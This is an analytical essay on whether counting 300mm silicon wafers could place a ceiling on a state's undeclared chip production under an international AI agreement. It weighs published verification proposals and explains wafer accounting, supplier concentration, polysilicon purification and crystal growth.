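# Counting 300mm silicon wafers to limit estimates of a state's chip production

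## Silicon wafers, wafer starts and what a count could bound

A silicon wafer is a thin, round disc of very pure crystalline silicon on which manufacturers build computer chips. Wafers come in several diameters, and manufacturers make almost all advanced chips on the 300-millimetre size (often called 12-inch), which a handful of companies supply worldwide. Chips made on 300-millimetre wafers include the processors that train and run AI systems, the memory chips that sit beside them, and the processors in ordinary phones.

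Some researchers want states to agree to limit AI chips, which would require ways for each state to check that the others comply. Wafers look promising because every chip is made on silicon. A state that has obtained a million wafers in a year cannot have made chips on two million, apart from some reuse. A count might therefore put an upper limit on estimates of a state's chip production, including production in secret factories. It is much less clear whether that limit would be tight enough to be useful, and much of the answer depends on bookkeeping.

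### From crystal to chip

Wafer makers melt highly purified silicon and slowly pull one large cylindrical crystal, called an ingot, out of the melt, a method known as Czochralski growth. SUMCO, a Japanese wafer maker, slices the crystal into discs no more than a millimetre thick, grinds them flat and polishes them to a mirror finish. *300mm Silicon Wafer* (2021), a product sheet from the American supplier Silicon Valley Microelectronics, lists a diameter tolerance of ±0.2 millimetres and a thickness of 775 ± 25 micrometres, with a variation of no more than 5 micrometres within a single disc.

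A chip factory, or fab, buys these blank discs and builds circuits on them in layers. It deposits a film, coats it with a light-sensitive material, projects a pattern onto the coating and etches the pattern into the film. It repeats these steps over months, dozens of times for an advanced chip. The finished wafer holds hundreds of chips, according to SIA (2023), the trade association of American chipmakers. The chips are then cut apart, tested and each put in a protective package.

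Each 300mm wafer that a count misses is enough for dozens of large AI processors, rather than hundreds. The wafer's face measures about 70,700 square millimetres. If no silicon went to waste, it would fit 88 processors of 800 square millimetres, which is near the largest size that current lithography machines can print in one exposure. The real number is lower because rectangles do not tile a circle and some chips fail.

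The industry measures fabs by wafer starts, usually per month. A wafer start is one blank wafer entering the production line to be made into chips. The US Code of Federal Regulations, under *Semiconductor manufacturing capacity* (2023), measures a wafer plant in wafers per year and a fab in wafer starts per year. For fabs whose products consist of wafers bonded on top of one another, it counts stacked wafers instead. Each stack uses at least two blanks, so mistaking stacked wafers for wafer starts would miss at least half of the silicon.

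Wafer starts are the right thing to count, rather than finished wafers, because a fab uses up a blank wafer as soon as processing begins, and it scraps some wafers before they are finished.

### Kinds of wafer

A prime wafer is a new wafer that meets the specification for making saleable chips. SEMI, the trade body for companies that supply chip factories, publishes the standards that buyers and sellers refer to. Its *Specification for Polished Single Crystal Silicon Wafers* covers prime wafers with at least one polished face. A wafer with nothing further added is a polished wafer. If the maker grows a very thin, very uniform layer of crystalline silicon on top, it becomes an epitaxial wafer, which SEMI covers in a separate standard.

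Chipmakers widely use polished wafers for memory and epitaxial wafers for logic (processors). Demand for AI affects both markets because an AI accelerator uses both kinds of wafer, with stacked memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) placed beside the processor. In its results for 2025, SEMI (2026) attributed the recovery in wafer shipments to epitaxial wafers for logic and polished wafers for HBM.

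Fabs also consume wafers that never become chips. They use test wafers, including those called "monitor wafers" and "dummy wafers", to check, tune or fill equipment. Wafer makers sell new wafers for this purpose, which SEMI's *Specification for Polished Monocrystalline Silicon Test Wafers* covers. SEMI's *Specification for Polished Monocrystalline Silicon Premium Wafers* (2007) describes a better grade for more demanding checks, used to count stray particles, monitor metal contamination and measure how fine a pattern the lithography step can print. Packaging also uses some silicon. The wafer maker Okmetic's product page, *300 mm polished silicon wafers*, offers wafers for use as carriers, which support a delicate wafer during handling, and as interposers, which hold the wiring that joins a processor to its memory.

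A reclaimed wafer is a used one that a company has stripped and repolished so that a fab can use it again. A verifier cannot ignore reclaimed wafers on the assumption that they all go back to testing. SEMI's *Specification for Polished Reclaimed Silicon Wafers* includes requirements for reclaimed wafers meant for device production, at the 180 and 130 nanometre generations. Those generations are more than two decades old and far from those used for AI chips, but chips made on reclaimed wafers still count as production, and each of those wafers enters the verifier's account twice.

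### Why an agreement would need to know about undeclared production

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under the agreement's control. It divides the work into monitoring chips that inspectors already know about, finding existing chips that a state has hidden, and making sure that all newly made chips enter monitored facilities. If no new chips can escape monitoring, inspectors need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement begins; otherwise, they have to keep searching.

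*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose Article VI would have an international body coordinate the monitoring of chip factories and "key inputs to chip production", so that no unmonitored supply chain could form. The article would also let the treaty's executive council cap annual output of AI chips, which would be hard to enforce without knowing how many chips a state has made.

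Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers three ways a state might make chips in secret. It could declare a fab and its machines but under-report their output, install extra machines inside a declared fab, or build a fab that it never declares. Baker suggests several checks against each, including, in all three cases, monitoring purchases of chip-making materials for any that the state has not declared.

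There is a reasonable case for not worrying much about secret fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because such a fab is too complex and too large to build unnoticed. They expect this to change only as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, and even then they think hidden data centres would be harder to find than hidden fabs. The US Department of Commerce similarly wrote in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), a rule on chip subsidies, that new capacity needs expensive equipment and several years of work, and is unlikely to go unnoticed. But the department had in mind companies whose investments the trade press follows, and a plant that a government is trying to hide would be harder to detect. A material count bears directly on under-reporting at a known fab, where the fab's size doesn't help much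 because the only secret is how many wafers pass through it.

This literature mentions wafers only briefly. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, name silicon wafers as a material to which authorities might restrict access, which is different from counting them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tracking raw materials and component parts as moderately feasible, with one to three years of preparation, and leaves the details to future work. It also questions whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

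A blank 300mm wafer could become AI processors, phone memory or power electronics, so a count of all such wafers puts an upper limit on the combined production of every kind of chip made from them. To learn anything about hidden AI chips, a verifier would need the declared wafer starts of every 300mm fab in the country, including those that have nothing to do with AI.

### The wafer bound

Nuclear inspectors already reason this way. Baker notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency could conclude that a state has a secret facility if nuclear material had left peaceful use and did not turn up at any declared site. Baker also notes that the agency's standard agreements exclude accounting at uranium mines and mills, so inspectors cannot assume they know about all of a state's uranium. Wafer accounting would have the same gap if it left out the plants that make the wafers.

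Carried over to wafers, the reasoning runs as follows. Take one state and one year. The wafers available to its fabs are those in stock at the start of the year, plus those made at home, plus imports, plus used wafers that came back through reclaim. Some of these the state exported, some remain in stock at the end of the year, and some went to purposes that make no chips. Fabs can have started at most what is left:

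> wafer starts ≤ opening stock + domestic wafer output + imports − exports − closing stock + reuse through reclaim − uses that make no chips

The sign is "at most" because wafers also break or go to waste in ways that nobody records, and each loss leaves fewer for the fabs. The right-hand side is the wafer bound, the largest number of wafer starts consistent with the wafers that the state could have obtained. Subtract the starts that the state has declared, and the remainder is a ceiling on hidden starts:

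> hidden starts ≤ wafer bound − declared starts

This is simple arithmetic if every number is true, but a verifier has to assume that some are false. The effect of an error depends on which side of the sum it is on.

A state that is hiding chip production gains by exaggerating the deductions. It might report that it used many wafers for testing, or shipped them abroad, when in fact it made chips on them. The verifier can guard against this by subtracting only what it can confirm: exports that the receiving country has acknowledged, closing stock that an inspector has seen, and test use that leaves some physical or documentary trace. It counts all other wafers as ones a fab might have started. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has a similar rule for chips, under which a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the treaty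 body has certified its destruction. This caution loosens the bound, so an honest state that cannot document its test wafers will appear to have room for a secret programme.

If the verifier misses an addition to the state's wafer supply, such as a smuggled shipment, a stockpile from before the agreement or an unknown wafer plant, the calculated bound will be too low and the state may be able to exceed it. The verifier therefore needs high estimates of the wafers added to the supply and low estimates of those removed.

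Declared starts are also among the deductions. A state could report more starts at its declared fabs than took place and send the spare wafers elsewhere. The declared figure must therefore also be checked, for instance with the instruments on chip-making machines that Baker proposes for monitoring production.

### A small example

Suppose that a state has no wafer maker of its own and exports no wafers. Its figures for the year, in thousands, might look like this:

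| Thousands of wafers | Test use confirmed | Test use not confirmed |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Opening stock | 200 | 200 |
| Imports | + 1,000 | + 1,000 |
| Closing stock | − 150 | − 150 |
| Reuse through reclaim | + 100 | + 100 |
| Test use | − 150 | 0 |
| **Wafer bound** | **1,000** | **1,150** |

If inspectors cannot confirm test use, the bound on total starts rises by 15 per cent, but the ceiling on hidden starts can rise by much more. Suppose the state has declared 900,000 starts and inspectors accept that figure. The ceiling on hidden starts is then 100,000 with test use confirmed and 250,000 without. If the inspectors could not see the closing stock either, it would rise to 400,000. The ceiling is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest uncertainty in either number can be larger than the ceiling itself.

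If test use is confirmed but smugglers bring in 100,000 wafers that the verifier never sees, the verifier will still calculate that hidden starts cannot exceed 100,000. The state will have enough wafers for 200,000 hidden starts.

Stocks matter less over a longer period. One year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so in a total over several years only the first opening figure and the last closing figure remain. A secret stockpile from before the agreement therefore enters the sum only once, while a steady undercount of imports adds to the error every year.

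### Converting area and weight into wafers

The figures a verifier could obtain are often given as areas or weights. SEMI reports the industry's shipments in million square inches (MSI). A 300mm wafer has an area of about 109.6 square inches, so one MSI corresponds to roughly 9,100 wafers, and a million wafers to about 109.6 MSI.

SEMI put the world total for 2025 at 12,973 MSI, which would equal about 118 million wafers if all of it were 300mm. The actual number of 300mm wafers was smaller because the total includes every diameter. SEMI's *Silicon Wafer Shipment Statistics* also combine polished, epitaxial and unpolished wafers with new test wafers, and leave out silicon for solar cells.

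A 300mm wafer of the standard thickness, 775 micrometres, contains about 54.8 cubic centimetres of silicon and, at 2.33 grams per cubic centimetre, weighs about 128 grams. A million wafers weigh about 128 tonnes before packaging. The permitted variation in thickness changes a wafer's weight by about 4 grams either way. Unusual products vary much more. Okmetic lists 300mm wafers from 600 to 1,000 micrometres thick, which would weigh roughly 99 to 165 grams each. A customs record that gave a consignment's weight but not the thickness of its wafers would leave that much doubt about how many it contained.

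## Three views on whether counting wafers works

Researchers who write about verifying AI agreements have discussed chip-making materials in general, customs records and fab inspections, but have not argued in detail for or against counting wafers. Applied to blank wafers, their arguments support three views: a count would work, it would give too loose a limit or count the wrong thing, or it would be useful as one check among several.

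### That a count would work

Each wafer start requires its own blank wafer unless the chipmaker reuses blanks, though reducing defects or designing smaller chips can yield more good chips per wafer. Few other inputs are needed in such fixed amounts. A fab can run its machines longer and recycle some of its chemicals, so its purchases of machines and chemicals are a poorer guide to how much it has made.

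Fabs also use up wafers and have to replace them. A state could buy lithography machines before an agreement, hide them, and use them for years, with only spare parts and maintenance to reveal them. The same fab would need new wafers every month, or a stockpile large enough to last. A verifier who missed the purchase of the machines would have another chance to detect the fab each time wafers were delivered.

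Until recently almost all of those deliveries came from the same few sellers. According to Silverado's *China’s Underestimated Semiconductor Silicon Wafer Industry* (2026), an analysis by a Washington think tank, five firms made 98 per cent of 300mm wafers in 2021. The leading producers across all wafer sizes in 2024 were:

| Wafer maker | Headquarters | Share in 2024, all sizes |
| --- | --- | ---: |
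| Shin-Etsu | Japan | 29% |
| SUMCO | Japan | 19% |
| GlobalWafers | Taiwan | 14% |
| SK Siltron | South Korea | 12% |
| Siltronic | Germany | 11% |

These shares add up to 85 per cent. This later figure includes smaller wafers, where the market was already less concentrated, so the drop from 98 per cent does not measure a loss of 300mm business. On the 2021 figures, the authorities of Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Germany could together have asked for sales records covering nearly all the world's supply of 300mm wafers. They might have needed some help from other countries, since the five firms also have plants abroad.

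A count could also ease a general problem with verification. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from Oxford University, Harack, Trager and colleagues note that proving something is not happening often takes an exhaustive search for every way it could be happening. For secret fabs, that means searching the country for buildings. If inspectors can account for every wafer, a secret fab has no wafers to process, wherever it is. But they would still have to prove another negative, that the country has no secret wafer plant. The count makes the search easier only if wafer plants are harder to hide than fabs, or if few states can build them.

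Fabs might object less to wafer counts than to other inspections. Harack and colleagues expect leading chipmakers and their home governments to resist mutual checks on chip production, which could expose trade secrets. An inspector who counts boxes of blank wafers as they arrive can roughly estimate a fab's output while learning very little about its manufacturing process.

The nearest thing to a published proposal is in an appendix to Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification. Baker imagines an agreement under which states report their advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to an international organisation. He lists checks against each of the three ways to make chips in secret:

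- **A declared fab under-reports its output.** Inspectors go through the fab's procurement, looking for "undeclared purchases of chip manufacturing materials". Instruments on the machines measure production, and monitors at the exits look for chips leaving unannounced.
- **A declared fab has undeclared machines.** Inspectors search the fab's purchases for machines as well as materials. They also inspect the rooms and compare the building with its declared design, in case some rooms are secret.
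- **Nobody has declared the fab at all.** Inspectors have no purchase records to open, so they turn to the other side of the sale and monitor what the suppliers of fabs are selling. Satellites and other intelligence look for construction, and short-notice inspections settle suspicions about particular sites.

Baker adds that suppliers that are especially centralised might also get video cameras and perimeter monitoring. The five wafer makers would have been obvious candidates, given their 2021 market share.

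He offers all this to show that methods with precedents in nuclear arms control could work, and labels it "not a policy suggestion". He thinks that if verifiers combined the instruments on machines, all the methods for finding undeclared machines, inspections for diverted chips, and a waiting period before owners may destroy old chips, they could have at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting an attempt to get AI chips to secret locations. Monitoring purchases is one part of this combination, and he gives no separate figure for it.

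In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that governments use customs data to track critical hardware and raw materials. Under their proposal, imports far above the known needs of a region's declared facilities would indicate a violation. Their example is a surge in high-performance processors, but a verifier counting wafers would make the same comparison between supply and declared need.

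The general method and the market shares have both been published. Baker writes of "materials" and does not mention wafers. Barnett and colleagues mention wafers, but as something to restrict. The claim that wafers are the right material to count, because they are rigid, recurring and until recently came from five firms, draws on these sources together, but none of them makes it.

### That it would be too loose, or would count the wrong thing

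A count that relies on foreign sellers fails against a state that makes its own wafers. Wasil and colleagues describe the same weakness for chips, listing local manufacture as a way to evade customs monitoring. Even when the five big firms made 98 per cent of the world's wafers, the other 2 per cent came to a million for every 50 million produced in a year, and all of those could have been in one country. That remaining share has since grown. Silverado reports that Chinese firms' share of world wafer capacity, across all sizes, rose from 3 per cent in 2020 to 28 per cent in 2025.

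Legitimate demand also makes secret production hard to detect by counting wafers. The world's fabs use tens of millions of 300mm wafers a year, mostly for chips that no AI agreement would limit. If a wafer yields fifty good AI processors, a secret batch of 100,000 needs 2,000 wafers for its main dies. That number could be within the rounding error of a large chipmaking country's annual figures.

Other inputs to AI chips are scarcer and more specific than wafers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours an international halt to dangerous AI development, has drafted a treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The notes to the draft suggest that monitoring start with the production of high-bandwidth memory and logic dies, followed by packaging, testing and server assembly, along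 with key inputs such as extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The notes do not list wafers, though "key inputs" could include them.

The draft's reasons mostly concern how few companies are involved. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips used in AI, and it makes most AI chips on versions of a single manufacturing process that probably only two or three of its plants can run. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory. They also say that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor in frontier AI chips, and that no alternative has comparable scale or yield. They think that, with so few plants to watch, an agreement could halt production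 altogether if tracking failed.

These later stages are also easier to connect with AI. The notes to the draft treaty point out that inspectors can tell an AI chip from a phone chip by its large high-bandwidth memory and its specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The draft therefore leaves its members free to trade other advanced chips among themselves, and it predicts little disruption outside AI. A blank wafer has none of these distinguishing features, so a wafer count could not exclude those other chips.

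The existing proposals mostly follow this order of priorities. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Their tables have rows for export controls on fab equipment, fab inspections and tracking chip production, but none for wafers or other materials. Barnett and colleagues rate controls on equipment and materials as medium in readiness, meaning they would take significant effort to put into practice. They see no technological obstacle to watching for new fab construction or verifying that a fab has shut down.

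Inspectors could instead estimate an upper limit on a fab's output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. If a machine exposes 150 wafers an hour, runs for 8,000 hours a year, and must expose each wafer 15 times, it can process at most 80,000 wafers a year, and ten such machines can process at most 800,000. Calculating this limit doesn't require knowing about wafer imports, test wafers or stocks. If the machines are EUV machines, the limit also applies only to fabs that can make advanced chips.

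But a machine count only measures a fab's capacity. If the fab in this example declares 500,000 wafer starts, its machines could process 300,000 more. Inspecting the machines can't show whether the fab started those extra wafers, but delivery records could. If the fab received 520,000 wafers and began the year with almost none in stock, it could have started only about 20,000 more than it declared.

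The argument from scarcity is a good reason to inspect memory and packaging plants before wafer plants, but a weaker reason to ignore wafers. A state that can secretly make its own memory, dies and packages will escape the checks at TSMC and SK Hynix, but it may still buy its wafers abroad. The notes to the draft treaty acknowledge that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips. The argument from home production is harder to answer, because good records in Japan and Germany do not help if a state makes wafers that nobody outside it has counted.

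### That wafer figures are one check among several

People who design whole verification systems generally expect each part to fail sometimes. Wasil and colleagues compare a good system to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid parts of one slice cover the holes in another. Harack and colleagues consider all verification tools imperfect and want to combine them so that they cover one another's weaknesses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, another MIRI report, assumes opponents who may spend billions of dollars on evasion. It favors measures that make a violation several orders of magnitude more expensive, but it also treats weaker measures as useful when combined.

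A wafer count is one of the weaker measures. It might force a cheating state to build a secret wafer plant as well as a secret fab. A wafer plant costs much less than an advanced fab, so this would not multiply the cost of cheating by a hundred, but the state would have a second large site to hide, with its own staff, suppliers and deliveries.

The MIRI report lists several measures that would produce wafer figures as a by-product, though it doesn't describe them that way. Under a supply-chain registry, a study of bottlenecks would identify the important plants in chip production, and these would register with a central verifier. Under chain of custody, firms would document each transfer of a component and where they stored it. Inspectors, cameras and staff interviews would check that fabs had the capacity they claimed and were not making or distributing chips without authorisation. The report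 rates these fab inspections, which include inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year.

These measures could supply most of the terms in the wafer bound. A registry that included wafer plants would supply domestic output, custody records would supply imports and exports, and inventory audits would supply opening and closing stock. A wafer count would then add little work, because inspectors would already be collecting most of the numbers.

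*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes somewhat further on suppliers. It proposes a global registry to which chip manufacturers, fabs and semiconductor suppliers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales, with regular and surprise audits. The registry is meant to show who makes frontier chips and where they go, but because it would include suppliers' sales records, it could easily cover wafers too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on AI chips with built-in verification features, calls for a registry of fabs and random on-site inspections to check that they are not making unregistered AI chips. Inspectors could use data on wafer deliveries to help decide which fabs to visit.

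Harack and colleagues would instead track specialised equipment and materials to identify all the relevant fabs. They give EUV machines as an example and refer readers elsewhere for details of the supply chain. For wafers, this means checking delivery addresses as well as totals. A shipment of 5,000 wafers to a warehouse with no connection to any declared fab is worth asking about even if the national account has a margin of 200,000. This may be the best use for wafer records in a country where the total is too imprecise to be useful, but it works only for wafers whose shipments someone has recorded.

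A wafer count adds more to other checks if it can fail independently of them. Suppose that inspections of a fab miss half of all cheating and a wafer count also misses half. If the misses are unrelated, the two together miss a quarter. If both rely on a ledger that the fab keeps, one false ledger defeats both, and together they still miss half. Sales records that a foreign wafer maker keeps for its own purposes are therefore more useful than the same figures from the fab. Harack and colleagues make the related point that intelligence and satellite images give states a parallel source to compare with official declarations.

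Nuclear inspection shows why the mixture matters. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to. The same safeguards repeatedly failed to detect facilities that states had not declared. The agency has investigated secret nuclear facilities in four countries. It acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and it had exceptional powers in Iraq after the Gulf War. Accounting seems to have worked well at facilities the inspectors knew about, but the others were found by other means. A wafer count that included suppliers' sales would cover more than those accounts did, so the comparison may slightly understate how well it would work.

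A state that discloses intelligence about a secret site may also reveal how it found out, and Harack and colleagues warn that this can make states reluctant to disclose violations. Sales and customs records mostly avoid this problem, so a government could cite an unexplained gap in the wafer account to justify an inspection, even if a spy had first told it where to look.

Baker's later work gives materials less prominence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. None is based on materials. The paper is about how states use large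 numbers of AI chips, and a wafer count could help with only one of its four goals, ruling out hidden data centres and hidden collections of chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as supplements to the main layers, and wafer figures would also fit as a supplement.

MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that "Covertly building a chip supply chain appears very difficult", and that international regulations with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. It also says that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and that tracking critical components such as EUV machines could prevent covert production for years. If this is right, counting wafers matters even less, because the secret production it guards against is unlikely.

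The judgement is plausible, but the report makes it in a brief note beside an entry on intelligence gathering and doesn't analyse in detail what a determined state could build. The judgement also concerns a whole secret supply chain, and a known fab could under-report its output without one. The report itself raises the concern that other ways of producing chips might become viable, particularly if highly capable AI systems help to develop them.

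Agreement among these reports should not count for too much, because a small, overlapping group wrote them. MIRI produced the draft treaty, the *Mechanisms* report and the paper by Barnett and colleagues. Barnett also co-wrote the report by Wasil and colleagues, and Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote the one by Harack and colleagues.

The layered position can also be too easy to accept. Almost any information is useful "as one check among several", but a check costs money and produces false alarms. Wafer figures are worth collecting only if they sometimes change what inspectors do. If a year's figures would look the same whether or not a state had cheated, collecting them adds paperwork and perhaps some false confidence.

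### The facts that divide them

What matters most is whether the state can make its own wafers. If it cannot make 300mm wafers good enough for advanced chips, or cannot obtain silicon pure enough to make them, foreign sellers' records cover nearly all the wafers its fabs can use. If it can do both, counting imports is not enough, and inspectors also have to count wafers at its wafer plants and look for plants it has not declared.

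Whether wafers are interchangeable also matters. A verifier who could distinguish the wafers that advanced logic needs from those for memory and older chips could exclude much of the legitimate demand and work with a smaller total. But if a fab can substitute an ordinary wafer for a special one with only a modest loss of yield, the verifier must count all of them.

The count itself can also be wrong. Outsiders may not know how many wafers a fab reuses or uses for testing. Even when everyone reports honestly, wafer makers' shipments may not match fabs' wafer starts because of stocks, delays and different definitions. The count works only if the total error is smaller than the number of wafers a dangerous programme would need, and both quantities can be estimated.

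The value of wafers as a supplementary check depends more on the records. Suppliers may have records that the buyer's government cannot alter, showing which fab bought which wafers and for which process. Wafers may also carry individual identifying marks, in which case a single wafer in the wrong building could be evidence of a violation, even if the country's annual totals are inconclusive.

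## What it takes to make 300mm wafers: polysilicon and crystal growth

To do without foreign wafers, a state has to purify silicon, grow it into crystals 300 millimetres wide, and cut and polish those crystals into discs. China already does all of this on a large scale. It is harder to establish how far China still depends on foreign silicon and machines, and whether any other state could make its own wafers unnoticed.

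### Purifying the silicon

Production begins with quartz, which is mostly silicon dioxide. Smelters heat it with carbon to remove the oxygen. The remaining silicon metal is 98 to 99.5 per cent pure (Rubin, 2025, *China Plans to Dominate a Key Semiconductor Material*). This is pure enough for aluminium smelting but far too impure for chips.

Refiners then react the silicon with hydrogen chloride to make trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at about 32°C, so they can distil it repeatedly to remove compounds of boron, phosphorus and metals that boil at other temperatures. In the Siemens process, which the commodity-price service ICIS calls the most widely used method, they mix the purified vapour with hydrogen and pass it over thin silicon rods heated to about 1,100°C. Silicon from the vapour settles on the rods, which thicken over several days. Workers break the rods into chunks and etch the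 surfaces to remove metal picked up during crushing. The product is called polysilicon because it consists of many small crystals.

The industry describes purity by the number of nines in the percentage, so 9N silicon is 99.9999999 per cent pure, with one foreign atom per billion. Each further nine cuts impurities tenfold, so 12N silicon would have one foreign atom per trillion. ICIS puts solar-grade polysilicon at 6N to 8N, with some premium cells using 9N, and semiconductor-grade at 9N to 11N. Rubin gives averages of 9N for solar and 12N for chips, and the German producer Wacker also says chip silicon must meet 12N.

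The higher figure is probably marketing. Bernreuter Research's *A silicon purity of 12N only exists in the world of marketers* cites measurements of Wacker's own material, in which the lowest total of dopants was 9 atoms per trillion. Dopants are elements such as boron and phosphorus that change how silicon conducts. Some add electrons and others remove them. Subtracting one kind from the other gave a best result of 5 per trillion, which is still closer to 11N than to 12N. The number of nines is also based only on dopants, so it leaves out carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and metals.

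Wafer makers add dopants on purpose, so the polysilicon must contain far fewer stray dopant atoms than the intended dose. A common type of wafer contains roughly 26 boron atoms per billion silicon atoms. The dopant residue in Wacker's polysilicon is about 3,000 times smaller and makes no practical difference. Solar silicon at 8N has 10 stray dopant atoms per billion, enough to upset the wafer's resistance. At 6N, the residue would be about 40 times the dose. Judged by dopants alone, the best solar silicon, at 9N, comes much closer to being usable.

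### Who makes semiconductor-grade polysilicon

Wacker and the American firm Hemlock are the two largest producers, according to Silverado, and Wacker says nearly half of the world's microchips start from its material. Tokuyama of Japan is another established supplier. The main Chinese entrant is Jiangsu Xinhua Semiconductor, which applied in February 2026 to list its shares in Shanghai.

The *Sponsor's Letter for the Listing of Jiangsu Xinhua Semiconductor* (China Merchants Securities, 2026) puts Xinhua's share of the Chinese market for semiconductor-grade polysilicon above 50 per cent and says foreign producers hold nearly all the rest. Chinese buyers therefore still import somewhat less than half of this polysilicon. The imported share could be higher for 300mm wafers alone, because Xinhua also supplies makers of smaller wafers and of silicon parts for machines. The letter calls Xinhua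 the only Chinese company able to supply 300mm wafer makers reliably on a large scale.

An underwriter has reason to flatter its client, but Xinhua's customer list suggests that its polysilicon is good. GMT8 Press' *The first IPO application of the Year of the Horse has arrived* (2026) lists the Chinese wafer makers Eswin, National Silicon Industry Group (NSIG) and TCL Zhonghuan among Xinhua's ten largest customers. GlobalWafers and SK Siltron, two of the five big foreign wafer makers, also buy from Xinhua, though China Merchants Securities says the volumes are still small.

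Xinhua has two polysilicon lines, with capacities of 8,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year. Comparing that with China's needs requires an estimate of how much polysilicon goes into each wafer. Sawing and polishing turn perhaps a quarter of each slice into dust and sludge, and growers discard the ends of every crystal and any section that doesn't meet the specification. If half of the silicon ends up in finished wafers, a 128-gram wafer takes about 250 grams of polysilicon.

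The industry's totals suggest a higher figure. Rubin reports that China had the capacity to make 3.25 million tonnes of polysilicon in 2024 and used 56 per cent of it, so it made about 1.8 million tonnes. Bernreuter Research's *Top Ten Polysilicon Makers Nearly All Chinese* (2025) puts China's share of world output that year at 93.5 per cent, so the world made about 1.95 million tonnes. According to The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives Into the United States* (2026), 2.4 per cent of world production was semiconductor grade, which is about 47,000 tonnes. The wafers that SEMI counted in 2025 would weigh about 15,000 tonnes if they all had the standard thickness of a 300mm wafer. That is about 3 kilograms of polysilicon per kilogram of wafer, or about 400 grams per 300mm wafer. Some of the polysilicon went into machine parts, stocks and Chinese wafers missing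 from SEMI's data, so the true figure is probably between 250 and 400 grams.

NSIG's *Reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange on the 2025 Annual Report* (2026) cites a SEMI forecast that 300mm fabs in mainland China will be able to process 3.21 million wafers a month in 2026. Supplying all of these fabs, including foreign-owned ones, would take between 9,600 and 15,400 tonnes of polysilicon a year. Xinhua's two lines could cover that if they ran at full capacity and all their output was good enough, but they have other customers and some of their output falls short of semiconductor grade. Still, losing Wacker, Hemlock and Tokuyama as suppliers would probably give Chinese wafer makers a difficult year or two rather than stop them.

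They could also draw on stocks. NSIG says it buys a class of raw materials sold by only a few suppliers under long-term agreements, and stockpiles them in case of trade disruption. The materials keep for a long time.

Xinhua also shows how much a semiconductor supplier can take from the solar industry. Zhongneng, a solar polysilicon producer, contributed the physical plant for Xinhua's first line as its share of the capital. Until 2023 Zhongneng also processed much of Xinhua's trichlorosilane, and it still supplies some of Xinhua's electricity. A state with a large solar industry already has the chemistry, the reactors and many of the engineers, so it mainly has to add cleaner distillation and handling.

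### Growing the crystal

A wafer has to be a single crystal, with all its atoms in one continuous lattice. The grower loads several hundred kilograms of polysilicon and a measured dose of dopant into a crucible of fused quartz, melts them at 1,414°C under argon, and touches a small seed crystal to the surface. Silicon freezes onto the seed as a machine called a crystal puller slowly lifts and turns it. The grower starts with a neck a few millimetres thick, so that dislocations (faults in the rows of atoms) run out to its sides, and then widens the crystal to just over 300 millimetres. A metre of crystal that wide weighs about 165 kilograms, and the whole crystal hangs from the neck. If a new dislocation forms, it multiplies and usually ruins whatever grows after it.

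**Convection.** The melt is hotter at the crucible wall than beneath the crystal, so it circulates. The Rayleigh number measures how strongly heat drives such a flow:

> Ra = g β ΔT L³ / (ν α)

Here g is gravity, β the liquid's thermal expansion, ΔT the temperature difference, L the depth, ν the viscosity and α the rate at which heat diffuses. Because the depth is cubed, a melt twice as deep has eight times the Rayleigh number. The melts needed for 300mm crystals are deep enough to be turbulent. Turbulence carries warm and cool patches to the crystal at random, making it grow unevenly and leaving bands with too much or too little dopant.

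Growers use magnets to slow the flow of the melt. Molten silicon conducts electricity, so electric currents form in it when it moves through a magnetic field, and the field pushes on those currents against the direction of flow. The large pullers for 300mm crystals often use superconducting magnets.

Molten silicon slowly dissolves its quartz crucible, which adds oxygen to the melt. Most of this oxygen escapes from the surface as silicon monoxide gas, but some enters the crystal, typically around 10 atoms per million. That is about a million times the concentration of dopant residue in Wacker's best polysilicon. Some oxygen is useful because it strengthens the wafer and forms specks that trap stray metals away from the transistors, but too much causes defects and can warp the wafer. As the melt is used up, it touches less of the crucible, so the grower must keep adjusting the rotation, argon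 flow and magnetic field to hold the crystal's oxygen level steady.

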